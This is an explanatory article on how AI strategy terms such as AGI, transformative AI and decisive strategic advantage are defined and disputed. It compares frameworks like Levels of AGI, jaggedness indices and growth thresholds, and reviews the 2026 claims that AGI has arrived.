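# What the basic terms of AI strategy mean: artificial general intelligence, transformative AI, takeoff and strategic advantage

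## Why AI strategy depends on a few disputed terms

AI strategy is the study of which long-run choices about artificial intelligence would lead to good or bad outcomes, and for whom. It bears on questions such as whether a government should fund a national AI laboratory, and whether the most capable systems should belong to a few actors or to many. Arguments in the field rely on a few terms. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means, roughly, AI with human breadth and level of ability. *Transformative AI* means AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *Takeoff* and *intelligence explosion* refer to rapid progress beyond human level, and a *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to dominate the world. Writers define each of these terms in incompatible ways, so two people can use the same term to make different claims.

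In early September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's new model, Astra. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts this with the view of Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, who called current models astounding but said that AGI had "absolutely" not arrived. The two men used different tests. Huang had told an interviewer in March that AGI meant the ability to create a billion-dollar company, though his September post did not repeat that test. Halperin judged the models against the abilities of a well-educated adult. He also looked at real interest rates (rates after inflation), which should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth if AGI is about to raise growth. Rates had not risen nearly as much as the boldest growth forecasts imply.

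Both could be right. A model might be able to found a valuable company and still fail at chores that an educated adult finds easy, and bond markets would reflect neither fact until investors expected much faster growth. But some of the disagreement is factual. Nobody has yet seen an AI model build a billion-dollar business, so Huang's claim is unproven even by his own test. He also sells the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. Halperin's evidence has a gap too. He described spending three hours supervising a model as it moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify, but that model was GPT-5.6, not Astra.

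### A short history of the terms

The idea of an intelligence explosion dates from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the later notion of a "singularity" to this passage. Good also believed that the way to build the machine was to understand the human brain or human thought better, and his paper offers a theory of how groups of brain cells represent meaning. The explosion argument does not depend on that theory and has lasted longer.

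Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, also wrote about advanced AI in the same year. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that Simon expected machines that could take over any human function in an organisation, and discussed them purely as an economic matter. Definitions of AGI still divide over whether to compare the machine with a mind, as Good did, or with a worker, as Simon did.

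The term AGI came into use later. According to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), it was the name adopted by a small group of researchers who still wanted to build thinking machines during the "AI winter" of the 1990s, when the field was at a low point. They emphasized generality. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now use the word to mean superhuman intelligence, or even consciousness. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. AGI therefore arrived several years ago by some older definitions but has yet to arrive by others.

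The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) turned attention to AI beyond human level. Bostrom asked what would happen if one project reached superintelligence well ahead of its rivals. The book made "decisive strategic advantage" a standard term, along with "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

The term "transformative AI" came out of a practical problem. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) was helping a philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, decide how much priority to give to AI, and wanted to know how large its effects could be. It did not matter for that purpose whether the systems would resemble human minds, so Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its impact, with the largest changes in history as the yardstick. A system that only sped up science, or only made mass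 surveillance cheap, might qualify while lacking most human abilities. Open Philanthropy later published a note to stress how extreme a change it had in mind, because other people were using similar phrases for much smaller ones. Even after that, some writers meant a change like the one electricity brought, and others meant something far more drastic. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) aims to clear up this ambiguity.

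By 2017 Carrick Flynn, who worked on AI strategy at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that confusion of this kind was holding up the whole field. Flynn coined the phrase "disentanglement research" for work in areas where, as quoted in the EA Forum's *Disentanglement research*, "the core concepts, questions, and methodologies are under-defined", and named Bostrom as a model of how to do it. Flynn argued that most concrete policy work had to wait for such research, because early mistakes would be hard to reverse and nobody could say with confidence whether, for example, patent and copyright law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, or whether developers should face strict liability for accidents. One reader replied that waiting is risky too, since less careful people will write the policy in the meantime. Flynn no longer endorses the post, but the phrase caught on and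 was later used in career advice such as *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*.

### Words, definitions and referents

Untangling these terms largely means distinguishing words, definitions and referents. A word is a label, a definition is a rule for applying it, and a referent is whatever the label picks out in the world, if anything. Huang and Halperin used the same word but defined it differently. Different definitions can also have the same referent. For example, if the first machine able to found a billion-dollar company were also the first to match an educated adult at every mental task, the choice between those tests would hardly matter. Whether it matters therefore depends partly on how AI develops, which careful wording cannot settle.

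People sometimes change what a term refers to partway through an argument. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* includes a complaint from an unnamed AI governance specialist that people use "TAI" (transformative AI) both for a particular AI system and for a general state of affairs in the world. Suppose someone argues that transformative AI is thirty years off, so there is no hurry to secure it against theft. Thirty years may be a sound estimate of when the economy will look different, but a thief would steal a system, and that system might exist decades earlier.

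A related mistake is to treat a process as a threshold. Something can cross a threshold on a particular date, but no single date describes a process, which has a beginning, a speed and a duration. AGI and decisive strategic advantage are threshold terms on most definitions, while takeoff and intelligence explosion are processes. Transformative AI is awkward to classify because the term identifies a system by the transition it brings about, and a transition such as the industrial revolution has no exact date. The same specialist was wary of language that suggests risks suddenly become catastrophic at a discrete point, such as AGI. Ben Goertzel, one of the AGI pioneers Musser interviewed, calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

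Arbitrary lines are still useful, because a law or contract needs a condition that is either met or not. But the technology keeps advancing after the line is drawn. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the initial threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, so officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade, and the controls grew steadily less effective.

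### Four kinds of definition and three purposes

That example comes from Matthijs Maas. His survey of the field's vocabulary, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023), collects 101 definitions across 69 terms and sorts them by the feature of advanced AI they focus on.

| Definition by | Example terms | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form: what the system is like | Strong AI, AGI, superintelligence | Familiar, and neutral about engineering methods | Ambiguous and hard to measure |
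| Development path: how people would build it | Seed AI, whole-brain emulation | Close to actual research programmes | Breaks down if the field changes its methods |
| Effect on society | Transformative AI, general-purpose technology | Allows comparison with past technologies | May be clear only in retrospect |
| Critical capability: what it could do or enable, including dangerous things | High-level machine intelligence, intelligence explosion, decisive strategic advantage | Marks the points that matter most for risk | Nobody can list every such capability in advance |

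Because the scheme sorts definitions, the same term can appear in several rows. Maas lists about twenty definitions of AGI by form, most of which compare the system with human abilities, and three more by economic effect, including OpenAI's, which refers to "most economically valuable work". "Frontier AI" is defined in one row by the computing power used in training and in another by what the model can do. Someone who says "we should regulate AGI" therefore hasn't specified even what kind of fact would trigger the regulation.

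The last row fits least neatly, because a singleton is a way of organising the world and a decisive strategic advantage is a position that some agent holds. Neither is a capability of an AI system in the ordinary sense. To include the singleton, Maas has to add a bracketed phrase before Bostrom's definition, so that the entry covers AI capabilities sufficient to support such an order. Whether terms of this sort apply also depends on rivals, institutions and timing, so testing the machine alone cannot settle it.

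Maas judges definitions by what people need them for, rather than looking for one that is best overall. Researchers who want to build advanced AI need to agree on a goal and the steps towards it, so definitions by form or by development path suit them. Definitions by effects and capabilities are more useful to people who study AI's consequences. People who want to regulate AI need a definition that officials and courts can apply. Maas finds capability definitions the most promising for this purpose, although many are still too loose for a statute. Maas also cites work by Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers lean towards definitions by technical function, while policymakers more often define AI by its likeness to human performance.

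Many definitions can coexist without confusing anyone because they serve different purposes. Problems arise when people use a definition for a purpose it wasn't made for. "As capable as a human across the board" may be a good goal for a laboratory, but an inspector cannot check it. A legal definition can be precise and still cover less than its drafters intended. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s was meant to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, and it banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit.

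### Capability, deployment and social change

Even people who agree on a definition can be forecasting different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, separates three stages. In the first, a system with a given capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that developed it. In the second, deployment, people build that capability into widely used products or ways of working. In the third, social transformation, AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states on a large scale. AI researchers usually forecast the first stage and economists the last. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be correct.

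The time between the stages is an empirical question. Electricity is the usual precedent. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Sarma and colleagues give reasons to doubt that AI will take this long. Companies can distribute software almost instantly over the internet, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sufficiently capable systems might also help with their own deployment.

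The ChatGPT figure shows only that the step from capability to deployment can be very short. With electricity, the long delay came later, between deployment and measurable gains, and a count of users is not evidence about that delay. AI might shorten it by speeding up its own adoption, but that is a conjecture about future systems. The gap between capability and deployment could also widen, since a developer may hold back a powerful model for legal or strategic reasons. Strategists therefore have good reason to distrust the old lag as a guide to AI, but they don't have a reliable figure to replace it.

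Different decisions should respond to different stages. A model that can find flaws in critical software is a security problem as soon as it exists, even if it doesn't count as AGI and the public can't use it. Policies on jobs and education can respond to changes in the economy, which leaves more time to observe and adjust. There is some evidence that definitions affect what people recommend. In RAND's 2024 wargames about the arrival of AGI, participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. These two influences are hard to separate because a more demanding definition usually puts AGI further off, which gives more warning.

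## Artificial general intelligence and human-level AI

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do nearly any industrial or military task that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Gubrud compared the machine with both a human mind and a human worker, but later writers have mostly used only one of these comparisons. They also disagree about which people the machine has to match.

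### The main definitions

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it more vaguely as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system might be smarter than most people but unable to work for a month without supervision, so it could meet the second definition and fail the first. A RAND forecasting study by Sarma and colleagues uses a close variant of the Charter's definition: systems able to perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. This variant omits autonomy, so a tool that needs a person to direct every step could qualify as AGI under it but not under the Charter.

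Researchers at Google DeepMind prefer a scale to a single line. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper that most people know as "Levels of AGI", rate systems on two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it performs that well, and it has two grades: narrow, for a clearly defined set of tasks, and general, for a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills. The performance levels are:

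- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than every human

The percentiles refer to adults who already have the skill in question, so a translation system is compared with people who can translate. Morris and colleagues think that "Competent AGI" comes closest to what many earlier writers meant by AGI. In 2023 they placed ChatGPT and its rivals one level lower, at Emerging. Their September 2025 revision still lists Competent AGI as "not yet achieved", but its examples are the same 2023 models. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the scheme for treating generality as all or nothing and proposed five levels of generality instead. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a system at the highest level can do the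 entire range of human cognitive tasks in every domain.

Burnell and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the earlier paper, published a more detailed scheme in March 2026. They divide intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Evaluators would give the same unpublished tasks to an AI system and a large sample of people, then calculate the share of people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system above the human median on all ten would match at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in it. Burnell and colleagues do not set either profile as the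 threshold for AGI. They also do not score any real system, partly because good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition are still scarce.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system able to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and scores models against that standard. The score covers ten domains of ability, based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10% of the total, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 9 out of 10 for general knowledge, and 4 out of 10 for working memory. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, which is the ability to retain new information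 from recent experience. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only these two models.

The scores for each domain are more informative than their total. A model could reach 90% while forgetting everything it learned the day before, and few people would consider it nine-tenths as capable as a well-educated adult.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks performance is the wrong measure of intelligence. A system may do well at a task only because its developers trained it on thousands of similar ones. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills on novel tasks, as *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) words it. By this standard, if two systems reach the same score, the one that needed far more preparation is less intelligent. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the test, puts a system into an unfamiliar video game, where it has to discover the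 rules and the goal by playing.

The most demanding definitions compare AI with the best people in each field. Some forecasters use the term top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) for a system at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) sets a similar standard for "full" AGI. It classes average human performance as "weak" AGI, and expert performance on most tasks, with limited autonomy, as "partial" AGI.

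### What the definitions leave open

These definitions all compare machines with people, but they use different groups of people. Most adults with a secondary education cannot translate Japanese into English at all, for example, so almost any language model would beat the median person on a test drawn up by Burnell and colleagues. Under "Levels of AGI" the model would have to match the median translator, and to count as TED-AI it would have to match the best. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd gives a reason to prefer skilled people as the standard: employers do not fill most jobs with randomly selected humans.

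Which tasks should count is equally unsettled. Morris and colleagues (2023) and Hendrycks and colleagues both leave out physical skills, while Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot under "generation". Taken literally, the Charter's phrase "economically valuable work" would include plumbing and nursing, but Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, once proposed a five-task test of AGI that included working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Failing such a test may show that a system is not AGI, but Morris and colleagues point out that passing would not be enough to show that it is.

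The Charter does not specify whether "most" refers to tasks or jobs, and a system could do most tasks without being able to do most jobs. Suppose that a system can do 90% of the kinds of task that make up paid work, and that an average job combines ten kinds of task at random. The system could then do the whole of only about 35% of jobs (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). The Charter also does not specify whether to count hours, workers or wages. In addition, the economic value of different kinds of work changes over time. If AI makes a kind of work very cheap, that work shrinks as a share of the economy, and whatever people still do better makes up a larger share. A company's models could therefore improve every year without bringing it closer to the target.

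Only some definitions mention cost. High-level machine intelligence, the term used in surveys of AI researchers, requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than workers. The Charter does not mention price, so a system that outperforms lawyers at ten times their fee would count. Speed raises the same difficulty, and Burnell and colleagues treat it as something to measure separately, since a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

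The remaining question is what help the system may have. Developers usually surround a model with a harness, software that gives it tools, stores its notes and lets it try again after a mistake. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, which improved the model's memory, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Nvidia had earlier raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100% without changing the model, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes in *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026). Nvidia's engineers added a lasting memory and a supervisor program that redirected the model whenever it kept repeating itself. Chollet objected that the 100% came from the public demonstration games and was not a perfect score on the benchmark itself.

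Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, including the harness, because that is what people use and outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They admit that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. It can also spoil a test of memory, since a system that looks up historical dates on the internet shows only that it can search. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison get the same tools.

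### Jaggedness

A single standard of "human level" is harder to apply because AI's strengths and weaknesses differ from people's. Researchers call this unevenness "jaggedness", after a 2023 study of office workers in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that the tasks AI could do were not the ones that people found easy. Early in 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, noted that AI agents could already surpass human experts on tasks done in one go, but Claude Opus 4.5 could not run a profitable vending machine. She attributed this to missing abilities such as learning on the job and flexible long-term memory. Anthropic has since released Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, so the vending machine example may be out of date.

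Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a jaggedness index to measure the effect. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation (how widely people's scores vary). This z-score is zero for average human performance and positive for anything better. They limit it to a range such as −3 to 3 so that one extreme result cannot outweigh the others. The index is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across all tasks. A model with the same z-score on every task has an index of zero, however high or low that score is.

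The worked example uses two tests and two of Google's older models. On a school mathematics competition, the human average was 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, a z-score of 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it solved 41% against a human average of 64.2%, a z-score of −1.02. The average of the two z-scores is 0.49, and the jaggedness index is 1.50. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, had z-scores of 2.29 in mathematics and 0.47 on ARC-AGI-1, which give an average of 1.38 and an index of 0.91. It scored above the human average on both tests and improved most on ARC-AGI-1, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had been weaker.

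Gemini 2.5 Pro was above human level on average, but below it if "human level" means a minimum that a system must reach in every skill. "Levels of AGI" requires a given performance on most tasks, so a system can fail badly at some and still keep its rating. The 2026 paper on jaggedness describes AGI as a minimum level of ability across all skills, with peaks above it. Meredith Ringel Morris is the lead author of both papers, but the standards differ, and a jagged system can meet the first without meeting the second.

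A floor at the human median on every faculty is also a strict test, because individual people are uneven too. If the ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues were independent of each other, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the share would be larger, but still a minority. A machine that passed the test would therefore be more consistent across the faculties than most people.

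The index has its own weaknesses. The mathematics baseline comes from competition entrants, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the puzzle baseline is closer to ordinary people, so the two z-scores compare AI with different groups of humans. The limit of 3 also gives a model ten standard deviations above the human baseline the same score as one three above it, so the index would miss much of the growing gap in a field where AI increasingly outperforms people.

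How long jaggedness will last is uncertain. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that it has a common cause in missing abilities, above all metacognition. The paper contrasts AI with people, who notice a weakness and compensate for it, as a student does by working harder after a bad mark. On this view, developers who supplied the missing abilities would fix many separate failures at once. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, expects AI to stay extremely uneven. Morris and colleagues lean the same way, though they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to correct its own weaknesses. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists as an open question whether jaggedness is a real property of AI or only a result of measuring AI against people, who would themselves look jagged if measured against an AI system.

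The unevenness has practical effects, even if it partly depends on how capabilities are measured. Morris and colleagues expect that AI that is very strong in a few areas could transform some industries long before any system reaches human level in every area. They also suggest that very uneven systems will tend to complement workers, who can cover the gaps, while more even ones may have little effect on jobs until they become cheaper than people and then replace them quickly. This hypothesis has no data behind it yet. If it is right, a government that waits for AGI before preparing for job losses could be late in some industries.

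### One model, several verdicts

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examines how far the verdict on AGI depends on the definition. The paper's framework, DAF-AGI, rates definitions as high, partial or low on five criteria: whether people can turn the definition into a test with an agreed outcome, whether it requires breadth, whether it is explicit about autonomy, how precisely it specifies the standard of comparison, and whether its meaning is stable over time. The Charter's definition rated partial on all five. The definition in "Levels of AGI" rated high on breadth and autonomy. Hendrycks's and Chollet's definitions each rated high on three criteria, and no definition rated high on all five.

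Aguilera Briones then applied the definitions to a typical claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based simply on performance, if one accepted the choice of tasks. Under the Charter's definition, the result was unclear without evidence that AI was replacing labour on a large scale. "Levels of AGI" classed the systems as "Emerging", and they did not qualify as AGI under the other two definitions. The claim uses the same well-educated adult as Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but does not require the system to match that adult in all ten domains, which makes the test far easier to pass.

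The comparison explains well why people misunderstand each other, but its verdicts are out of date. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The "no" on Chollet's definition rests on the best entry in a 2025 competition, which solved 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. By August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had a verified score of about 92% on that benchmark, according to *August 2026* (2026), a guide to AI models by the marketing agency Green Flag Digital. The two tests were run under different conditions, but the gap is too large for the old verdict to stand. The "Emerging" rating goes back to models from 2023.

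GPT-6 Astra is a better test case. It scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had reported scores below 1% for both models in its title. Forrester, a consultancy, concluded that AGI had arrived by Forrester's own three criteria, though Astra barely passed two of them. Astra wrote its own software tools during a game, but Forrester credits it with teaching itself only within a single session. Bauschard (2026) looked at much the same evidence in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* and called the model "Proto-AGI".

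| Definition | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI Charter) | Bauschard finds no public evidence that it outperforms people at most such work | Not shown |
| Median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks ("Competent AGI") | No published rating; depends on the list of tasks | Arguable |
| Ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | No published profile, and no fixed threshold for AGI | No answer yet |
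| Well-educated adult in all ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No published score; learning that lasts one session would not earn full marks for memory | Probably not |
| Efficient learning of new skills (Chollet) | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Strong evidence for, but from one type of task |
| Top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) | Experts keep what they learn for years | No |

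Only some of these disagreements come from the wording. For three of the definitions, disagreement persists mainly because nobody has published the measurements, and a few months of testing could resolve much of it. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 isn't enough to show that a system meets Chollet's definition. The test consists of games, and a system might learn new games quickly without being equally quick to learn a trade. The score also doesn't show how much the developers prepared the system for puzzles of this type, which Chollet's definition was meant to take into account.

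### Has AGI arrived?

The dispute began well before Astra. Around the end of 2025, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argued that Claude Opus 4.5 more or less counted as AGI, at least by the Charter's standard. Cotra, who reports the claim in Planned Obsolescence, disagreed, citing the vending machine and other useful things that people could do and Opus 4.5 could not. One counterexample doesn't settle the matter under the Charter, which requires only "most" work, but it matters more under the Wikipedia definition that Cotra also quotes, which requires AI to match people at "virtually all cognitive tasks". Cotra did not think the label was worth arguing about much and proposed a different milestone, an AI population that could sustain itself without humans.

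In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes, with the subtitle "The evidence is clear". The four come from the humanities, social sciences and data science at the University of California San Diego. Johnson, in an article for the university, presents their argument as a reply to the question Alan Turing posed in 1950, when he proposed to judge a machine by whether it could pass as human in a text conversation.

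Their case rests on behaviour, and critics object that similar outputs do not make language models comparable to human intelligence. They argue that human intelligence is a natural phenomenon and the source of the concept itself, while people built language models by a known method, training them to predict text. This objection is serious if "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on inside a mind, but it has little force against the definitions in the table, which all concern what a system can do or learn. Morris and colleagues (2023) made "capabilities, not processes" their first principle for defining AGI because researchers have no agreed way to test for understanding or consciousness. They also cautioned that, in practice, Turing's test often shows how easy people are to fool.

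The heads of AI companies do not agree either. Todd reports that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years. In late August Sam Altman of OpenAI gave the end of 2026 as the date, and 新智元 connected his timing with OpenAI's plan to go public in 2027. The same week Huang told investors that AGI had been achieved "for many tasks", and said that the industry had not even agreed on what intelligence is. "For many tasks" is a large qualification, because AGI is supposed to be general. A week later he dropped the qualification and declared that AGI was here.

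OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to the same declaration when he launched Astra on 3 September. According to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival, and finished with "Welcome to the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that no contract depended on the term any longer and that it was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. But three days after the launch, 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported that OpenAI executives considered the work on AGI only 80% complete and expected to have an internal system by the end of the year.

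The two statements are compatible if Brockman meant a period rather than a test result, as Bauschard reads him. The smartphone era, for example, began with phones that lacked most of what phones do today. But a claim about an era is much weaker than a claim that a system meets the Charter's definition, and Astra's test scores cannot confirm or refute the claim about an era. Anyone acting on the announcement needs to know which work Astra can do without supervision, how reliably and at what cost.

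## Transformative AI

The standard definition of transformative AI (TAI), which Karnofsky gave in May 2016, is AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This definition is based on AI's effects, so it doesn't have to specify which people a machine must match, at which tasks and with how much help, as definitions of AGI do.

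Karnofsky chose those two revolutions because he believed both had permanently changed the nature of civilisation. He wanted to judge how large AI's effects could be, so his definition also covers systems that lack most human abilities. This breadth also mattered for his forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, because the forecast depended on there being many possible paths to it.

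### Karnofsky's longer definition

The short definition leaves a lot to individual judgment, so Karnofsky added a longer one. Under it, AI is transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

- Research: systems that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- Labour: systems that could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned over half of its wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
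- AI-centred technology: surveillance, autonomous weapons or something similar, advanced enough to be the main driver of a transition itself.

Only the last of these descriptions is purely a test of effect. The labour description concerns what a system can do and what it costs, so a system could meet it even if its developer kept it off the market. The research description combines an ability with a later historical judgment. The best-known definition of AI by its effect has therefore included tests of ability from the start. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither the longer nor the shorter definition strictly implies the other, but thought that AI meeting the longer one would quite likely meet the shorter one too.

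The labour description fixes its list of jobs in 2016. This avoids a problem with OpenAI's Charter, whose target moves as AI changes which work is valuable. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) raises the same problem for a proposal by the investor Vinod Khosla, who wanted AI to do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. The paper points out that machines have probably taken over more than 80% of the tasks that people did in 1800. That took two centuries, and Karnofsky's definitions set no time limit either, so a slow transition could satisfy his short definition. When the paper restates that definition, it adds that the transition happens over a much shorter period than the earlier revolutions.

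### Three levels of transformation

Other writers soon used the term more loosely. In 2018 Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, applied it to advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". That year Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, used it for AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. His definition describes the system rather than its effect. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone collected these definitions in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* and proposed three levels to replace them.

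All three levels involve "practically irreversible" change, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources available at the time. The levels differ in how many parts of life the change affects and how extreme it is.

| Level | Kind of change | Historical example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible, mainly in one domain | Nuclear weapons in warfare | Drone swarms that alter how wars are fought |
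| Transformative | Irreversible and broad enough to affect most important aspects of life | Electricity | Language interfaces that raise productivity across the economy |
| Radically transformative | Also extreme enough to shift measures of human progress and well-being | The Industrial Revolution | Systems that can collectively replace most current jobs |

Karnofsky's "transformative AI" belongs in the bottom row. Someone who calls AI transformative because it resembles electricity makes the more modest claim in the middle row, and the two claims require very different preparations. The lowest level is the least clear, because the definition does not specify how small a domain can be. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878. Its effect on typing is practically irreversible because it is now almost impossible to replace, but hardly anyone would call it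 transformative.

Their definitions cover any AI with the *potential* to cause such changes, because nobody can be certain of its effects in advance. This lets people use the term before the changes happen, but a system can also count as transformative even if it never causes them. The levels also don't have to arrive in order. Nuclear weapons changed warfare without leading to anything broader, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone caution that radically transformative AI might appear without a milder version first to serve as a warning.

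### Growth and productivity thresholds

Forecasters want a test that gives the same answer whoever applies it, and most have tried to base one on economic growth. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster, assuming that people use it wherever it would be profitable. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, so this means growth of roughly 30% a year. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) gives Cotra's figure as 20–30%.

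Cotra's test is how fast the economy would grow if people used a model, so a model that is never used outside the laboratory could pass it. Davidson's threshold concerns actual growth, which he calls "explosive" if world output rises by more than 30% in a year. He used this threshold to check whether economics gives a reason to dismiss forecasts of transformative AI, and concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain.

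Economists have also proposed a much lower bar for transformative AI. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2025 working paper by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, defines it as AI that increases growth in total factor productivity "by at least 3 to 5 times the historical averages". Total factor productivity is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it. RAND distinguishes this from capital deepening, in which workers produce more because they have more or better equipment. Total factor productivity in rich countries has grown by around 1% a year on average, so AI would have to raise that growth to about 3–5% a year to meet the definition. The wording is slightly ambiguous, because a rate that increases *by* three times, taken literally, reaches four times its old value, and because "at least" is followed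 by a range instead of a single minimum.

At a constant growth rate *g*, a quantity doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. The thresholds then compare as follows:

| Test | What has to grow | Yearly rate | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (recent trend) | World output | 3% | 23 years |
| Cotra | World output, if people used the AI wherever profitable | 20–30% | 2.6–3.8 years |
| Davidson | Actual world output | Over 30% | Under 2.7 years |
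| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Total factor productivity | 3–5% | 14–23 years |

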